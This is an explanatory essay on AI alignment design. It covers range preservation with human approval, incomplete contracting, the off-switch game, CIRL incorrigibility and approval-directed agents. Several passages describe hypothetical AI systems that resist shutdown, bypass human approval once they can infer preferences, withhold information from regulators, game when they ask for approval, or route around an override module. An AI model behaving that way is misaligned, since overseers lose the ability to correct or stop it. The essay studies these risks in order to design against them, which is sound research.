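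The same order would limit the means an AI may use. If someone asks for pink cars, the AI may paint them, but it may not steer water droplets through the air to create the illusion of pink. People's mental states may change because they notice a pink car, but not because the colour has a hidden effect on their brains. This would be very useful for approvals, because the AI could change a voter's mind with a graph she can understand but not with an imperceptible flicker on the screen.

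A treatment for ageing has to change molecules inside cells, which come late in the order. For cases like this, the post gives the example of a patient who can't follow the science but understands the claim that a change is necessary to keep her alive. An AI could then allow incomprehensible means when they are necessary for a comprehensible end. Q Home concedes that checking necessity is probably hard and may require another new idea.

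David Manheim rejected the premise that people can value only what they can comprehend. People have pursued delicious food for thousands of years without understanding the chemistry of food or the brain. They tried things and kept what they liked. He argued that this tells them about the foods they have tried, but less and less about foods that are more different from those.

Q Home answered that caring about tastes doesn't require caring about particular chemicals. People can want the present connection between chemicals and tastes to continue even if they don't know how it works, and an AI can preserve that connection without predicting which new foods people will enjoy. Manheim wasn't persuaded. He thinks people judge what they want through mental processes they don't understand and make up the reasons afterwards.

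Q Home has the stronger argument about the strict range rule, because leaving something alone takes less knowledge than improving it. That argument doesn't extend to approval. A society in which people live to 150 is the kind of distant point Manheim had in mind, and an AI that fills the gaps in what people have approved has to guess what they would think of such a society.

TsviBT worried mainly about AI systems that think in new ways. A mind capable of killing everyone would probably need ideas alien to humans, and human values would have to keep their meaning when it translated them into those ideas. Q Home proposes a chain of AI models. People can check the simplest one directly, and each model can detect whether the slightly more complicated one above it is planning something harmful. The post compares this to a series of Einstein clones, each a little less clever than the one before,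 that ends with a village idiot whom Einstein can't deceive.

TsviBT replied that a language in which an AI could think both safely and usefully was "almost just a restatement of the whole alignment problem". Q Home more or less agreed, but said that the post goes further by giving a measure of comprehensibility to base the language on. That measure is still informal. The author describes the scheme as conceptually simple, not practical, and nobody has tested whether each step in the chain would work.

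Charlie Steiner questioned the measure because humans and AI systems may not share one scale of complexity, so a plan that is simple for the AI could be complicated for people. Ease also depends on technology. Pink paint depends on a long industrial supply chain, and an AI that started with nothing might learn to manipulate humans before it could rebuild that chain. If designers instead count what is easy with today's technology, the AI will switch from paint to holograms, or to tampering with human minds, once those become easy.

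Q Home answered that several scales would work, as long as humans and the AI share them, and that technology has never changed what people fundamentally value. If it had, we would think that people who lived before modern technology had almost nothing worth valuing. The argument is fair about the past, but a treatment that ends ageing could be the exception.

Another commenter, TristanTrim, asked what would happen if people improved their own minds and came to care about more complicated things. Q Home said that the principle only has to hold for current human values. This is enough for an AI that does limited tasks in the present world, but the purpose of approval is to let the ranges follow values as they change. If values changed enough, somebody would have to define the ranges again.

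The box also includes too many variables. For example, the number of cars parked facing north is very easy to comprehend, but hardly anyone cares about it. An AI that protected every such variable would have to ask for approval for almost everything it did. And because the box doesn't weight any variable above another, it can't help with a grant that trades births against lifespan.

### Letting institutions fill the gaps

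People routinely give each other incomplete instructions, and the results are usually fine. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) examines why, and whether AI designers could use the same solution.

In economics, a *complete contingent contract* specifies what each side must do and receive in every possible state of the world. Almost nobody can write one. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves things out, since the parties don't expect delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies this reasoning to language models and concludes that a complete contract with an AI system is also infeasible in practice.

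Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. A human mover with the same contract walks around it. Courts and customs have added an *implied term* to her contract, so she knows she might have to pay for the vase or lose her job, and she would feel ashamed of breaking it.

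A grant that doesn't mention grief has the same kind of gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to fill such gaps by learning to predict which actions a community would judge wrongful, and to treat those actions as costly. They think it is as impossible for designers to load the community's norms into the machine as it is to write a complete contract. They also call predicting norms "a distinct research program" from learning preferences, because it studies stable patterns in a group rather than what one person wants.

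An AI could partly predict which actions people would condemn without learning what is good. Whether a community would condemn an action is a question of fact, and an anthropologist can answer it even for a society whose rules she finds absurd. Much of the evidence is public, in court records and everyday behavior. The AI would also be predicting whether people would judge an action wrong, not whether they would punish it, so it would gain nothing by hiding a vase it had broken.

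But predicting those judgements requires knowing a lot about people's values. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield change the example so that the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, and nobody cares about the vase. Then they make the vase sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. The robot makes the same movement each time, so it must know what people value to predict how they will react. An AI that could reliably predict these reactions would have learned most of those people's values.

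Norms are also least useful where a bound is about to move, because communities have no customs for situations that don't exist yet. For example, no community has customs about what a 140-year-old may owe her great-great-grandchildren. Those norms will develop while a life-extending treatment spreads, and the AI will influence them.

Parties to a contract sometimes leave a question open on purpose because they expect to know more later, when they can renegotiate it or let a third party decide. Approval works in much the same way. Voters settle the main terms and a regulator fills the gaps before the AI acts, much as Britain's fertility regulator approves each patient for mitochondrial donation. The AI then only has to notice that it has reached a gap, which is easier than knowing how to fill it, but if it doesn't notice, the regulator won't get the chance to decide.

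The regulator also needs enough information to decide. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the economists' distinction between *formal authority*, the right to make a choice, and *real authority*, the ability to have that choice carried out. A regulator that relies on the AI for all its facts may have only formal authority. They add that an AI might withhold information to keep its current reward if it expects people to rewrite it.

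Economists have also found that schools may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by test scores, because teachers paid by scores spend less time on whatever the tests miss. By the same reasoning, designers shouldn't reward an AI strongly for each year of life it adds, because years are easy to count but many of the things the voters ruled out without saying so are not.

### Approval as evidence

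How much the AI must know about values also depends on what an approval is for. The approval could be evidence about what people want, which the AI weighs along with everything else it knows. Or it could be a requirement, so that the AI may not act without it, however sure the AI is.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analysed the case for treating human decisions as evidence. A robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a person to allow the plan or switch the robot off. Acting is worth *U* to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it is uncertain what *U* is.

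If the human always allows good plans and stops bad ones, the robot never does worse by waiting for her decision. When it is unsure whether a plan is good or bad, it expects to do strictly better by waiting. It doesn't need a separate rule about obedience, because her decision gives it useful information about whether the plan is good.

Suppose an AI assigns a treatment a value of 10 if people would want it and −50 if they wouldn't. The table shows the value the AI can expect.

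| How sure the AI is that people want the treatment | It acts without asking | It asks, and people never make mistakes | It asks, and people wrongly refuse 2% of good treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 9 | 8.82 |
| 99.9% | 9.94 | 9.99 | 9.79 |

With these numbers, the AI asks for approval until it is about 99.6% sure that the treatment is good. At 90% it asks, even though people sometimes refuse a good treatment. At 99.9% it goes ahead without asking, because a mistaken refusal is now a bigger risk than a mistaken treatment.

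Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot that is certain of a person's preferences defers only to a perfectly rational person. They don't always consider this a defect, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. By the same reasoning, an AI that understood biology far better than any voter might not defer to voters. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. It showed that the robot's choice depends on five statistics, so a large enough change in them would change whether the AI asks for approval.

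Designers can't solve this by making the AI permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerated uncertainty gives the robot a stronger incentive to wait but makes it less useful, and that this loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Such an AI would ask before giving a treatment but would be bad at choosing which treatment to propose.

Their model also assumes that the person's decision is the only source of information about what she wants. They point out that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. In the example above, suppose the AI could find out exactly what people want by studying their behavior. It would then expect 9 without asking, but only 8.82 if it asked, because people sometimes refuse a good treatment. So it would prefer to bypass them even while it was only 90% sure.

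An AI may defer to people because they know something about its proper goal that it doesn't. But if their behavior reveals this, the AI can learn it and then has no further reason to defer. AI safety researchers call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. An AI that foresees this has a reason to avoid being switched off now, so that it can act on what it learns later.

Making the AI believe that it can't learn from people doesn't help, because it would then treat a refusal as uninformative and have no reason to respect it. If some of the AI's uncertainty can't be removed by any evidence, it chooses the plan that does best on average across the possibilities.

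The argument is less worrying if the AI learns the right values, since its decisions would then mostly be good. It might still lack facts that people have, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, and people would have lost their say. But approval matters because the AI may end up confident and wrong. Designers who could guarantee that it would learn the right values would have solved the value-specification problem and would hardly need bounds.

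Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows how easily that can happen. In CIRL, the framework behind the off-switch game, an AI learns what to value from a person. In Carey's example, the AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences. The person knows which it is and tells the AI what to do. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that makes the AI count the loss of 50 as a gain of 54.

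The faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the person says. In 5% of cases this loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Nothing else in the game is worth more than 2, so she can expect to lose overall. Adding a shutdown instruction changes nothing if the AI decides for itself whether to follow it. The AI is uncertain about her preferences, as the theory recommends, but that uncertainty doesn't extend to the part of its program that is wrong.

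A single yes is also weaker evidence of what a person wants than it may look. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when an action is best under both the person's true goal and another goal, an AI that observes the action can remain unsure which goal is the true one. Suppose an AI thinks a voter is equally likely to want long, healthy lives or just lower hospital bills. If approving the treatment is the only best choice under either goal, her yes leaves the probability of each at 50%. If a voter who wants lower bills would be just as happy with a different plan and picks between the two at random, her yes raises the probability that she wants healthy lives to two-thirds. In both cases, the AI still doesn't know what she would object to on questions the grant didn't cover.

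Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI's willingness to ask might also be evidence that its goals are good, because an AI with badly mistaken goals loses more when people overrule it. They recognize that an AI could exploit this by asking often about matters on which it expects people to agree with it and staying quiet about the others.

### Approval as a condition

If approval is a binding condition, the AI keeps asking for it even when it is sure of the answer, which is one form of *corrigibility*. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses the term for systems that cooperate when their creators step in to correct them, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. It compares an incorrigible system to an employee who is crafty enough to prevent every attempt to fire him.

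*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes three ways to build corrigible agents. Designers can make the agent uncertain about its goal, as in the off-switch game. They can make it indifferent to human intervention, as Armstrong and O'Rourke do. Or they can have it plan as if the intervention will never happen, which gives it no reason to prevent one. The last method would have a drawback for bounds, because an AI that planned as if people would never withdraw a grant might design a treatment that patients can't safely stop.

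None of these methods defines approval. Carey's version of a binding condition is a hard-coded override that makes the AI shut down on command. In the same game, it restores a good result because the person orders the safe action first and then a shutdown. A working AI earns 1 and a faulty one shuts down and earns 0, for an average of 0.9. The benefit disappears if the AI can find a course of action in which the shutdown command never reaches it. Carey concludes that designers should put the override in a small, simple module whose code they can verify, so that it still works when other parts of the system contain serious errors.

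The main difficulty with treating approval as a condition is that a small module can check a signature but not whether voters were free and informed. Defining "free and informed" accurately would require a large learned model of human life, which nobody could verify. The designers therefore probably can't build a single piece of software that tests for the kind of approval they want and that they can also trust.

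Two examples show how a learned definition could fail. Carey describes an AI that gives the same label to a good action and a bad one. It watches people choose the good action every time, concludes that it predicts them perfectly, and then performs the bad one. Similarly, an AI that didn't distinguish careful approvals from careless ones could pass every test of predicting how people vote and still act on careless approvals. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes an agent that modifies itself to do better on a narrow measure and loses concepts it no longer seems to need, such as consent, deception or harm. It then treats human corrections that involve those concepts as noise. The argument is theoretical, and the paper illustrates it with experiments but doesn't claim to have confirmed it in deployed systems.

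Designers could divide the work between the verified module and a learned model that can only block actions. The module would require a signature from the proper authority before any bound moved. The learned model would then check for signs that the approval was invalid or didn't cover a particular action, and could block that action. A flaw in the learned model would usually deprive people of a benefit rather than widen a bound by mistake. This design has the same weaknesses as any cautious reading, and the AI might also find a way around the module.

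Christiano's approval-directed agents rely more on human judgement than range preservation does. The agent, Arthur, estimates how highly his human overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Hugh usually doesn't rate anything, so he can oversee many agents at once. Arthur has no ranges to preserve and no separate goal, so human approval determines everything he does. Under range preservation, approval determines only which bounds may move.

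The essay argues that such an agent would fail gracefully. If Hugh were apathetic and gave careless ratings, Arthur would behave lazily but wouldn't aggressively pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values. Hugh also wouldn't have to settle every question beforehand, because Arthur would respond to new situations in whatever way Hugh would approve of.

But Arthur needs a definition of Hugh's hypothetical judgement. The easiest is what Hugh would say if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. This requires Arthur to share Hugh's concepts, including that of understanding, and Christiano lists the need for a shared vocabulary as one of his main concerns. Christiano prefers to give Hugh only a few hours at his desk, because thinking for much longer could change Hugh's priorities.

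Christiano also recommends that in high-stakes situations Arthur should sometimes consult the real Hugh, even when he knows what Hugh wants. That way, Arthur will also ask when he is wrong about what Hugh wants and doesn't realize it. When the decision concerns a bound on the human lifespan, Arthur should always ask.

The objection is therefore partly right. Approval requires designers to specify things that depend on human values, including some that they wouldn't have to specify under strict range preservation. But designers don't have to rank every possible future, and the approvers can make many of the hard trade-offs themselves when they review a real proposal. The table compares the three designs.

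| What designers must deal with | Full value learning | Strict range preservation | Range preservation with approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which variables matter | The AI learns them and how much each one matters | A list, with a measure for each | The same list |
| Acceptable values | A ranking of all possible combinations | The present range of each variable | The present ranges, then those in each grant |
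| Trade-offs | The AI must learn all of them | None, as long as every variable stays in range | Approvers decide them; the AI must find the linked variables |
| What counts as a human | Needed to know whose values to learn | Needed to measure lifespan and population | Needed for those measures and for deciding who may vote |
| What counts as approval | Not needed, since human answers are only evidence | Not needed | An approver, a voting rule and a test of whether people were free and informed |
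| Gaps in the instructions | The AI fills them from what it has learned | The AI stays within the ranges | The AI reads the grant narrowly or asks a regulator |
| Likely result of a mistake | The AI confidently pursues the wrong future | Unlisted variables have no protection, and people lose some benefits | The same losses, and an invalid approval may also widen a bound |
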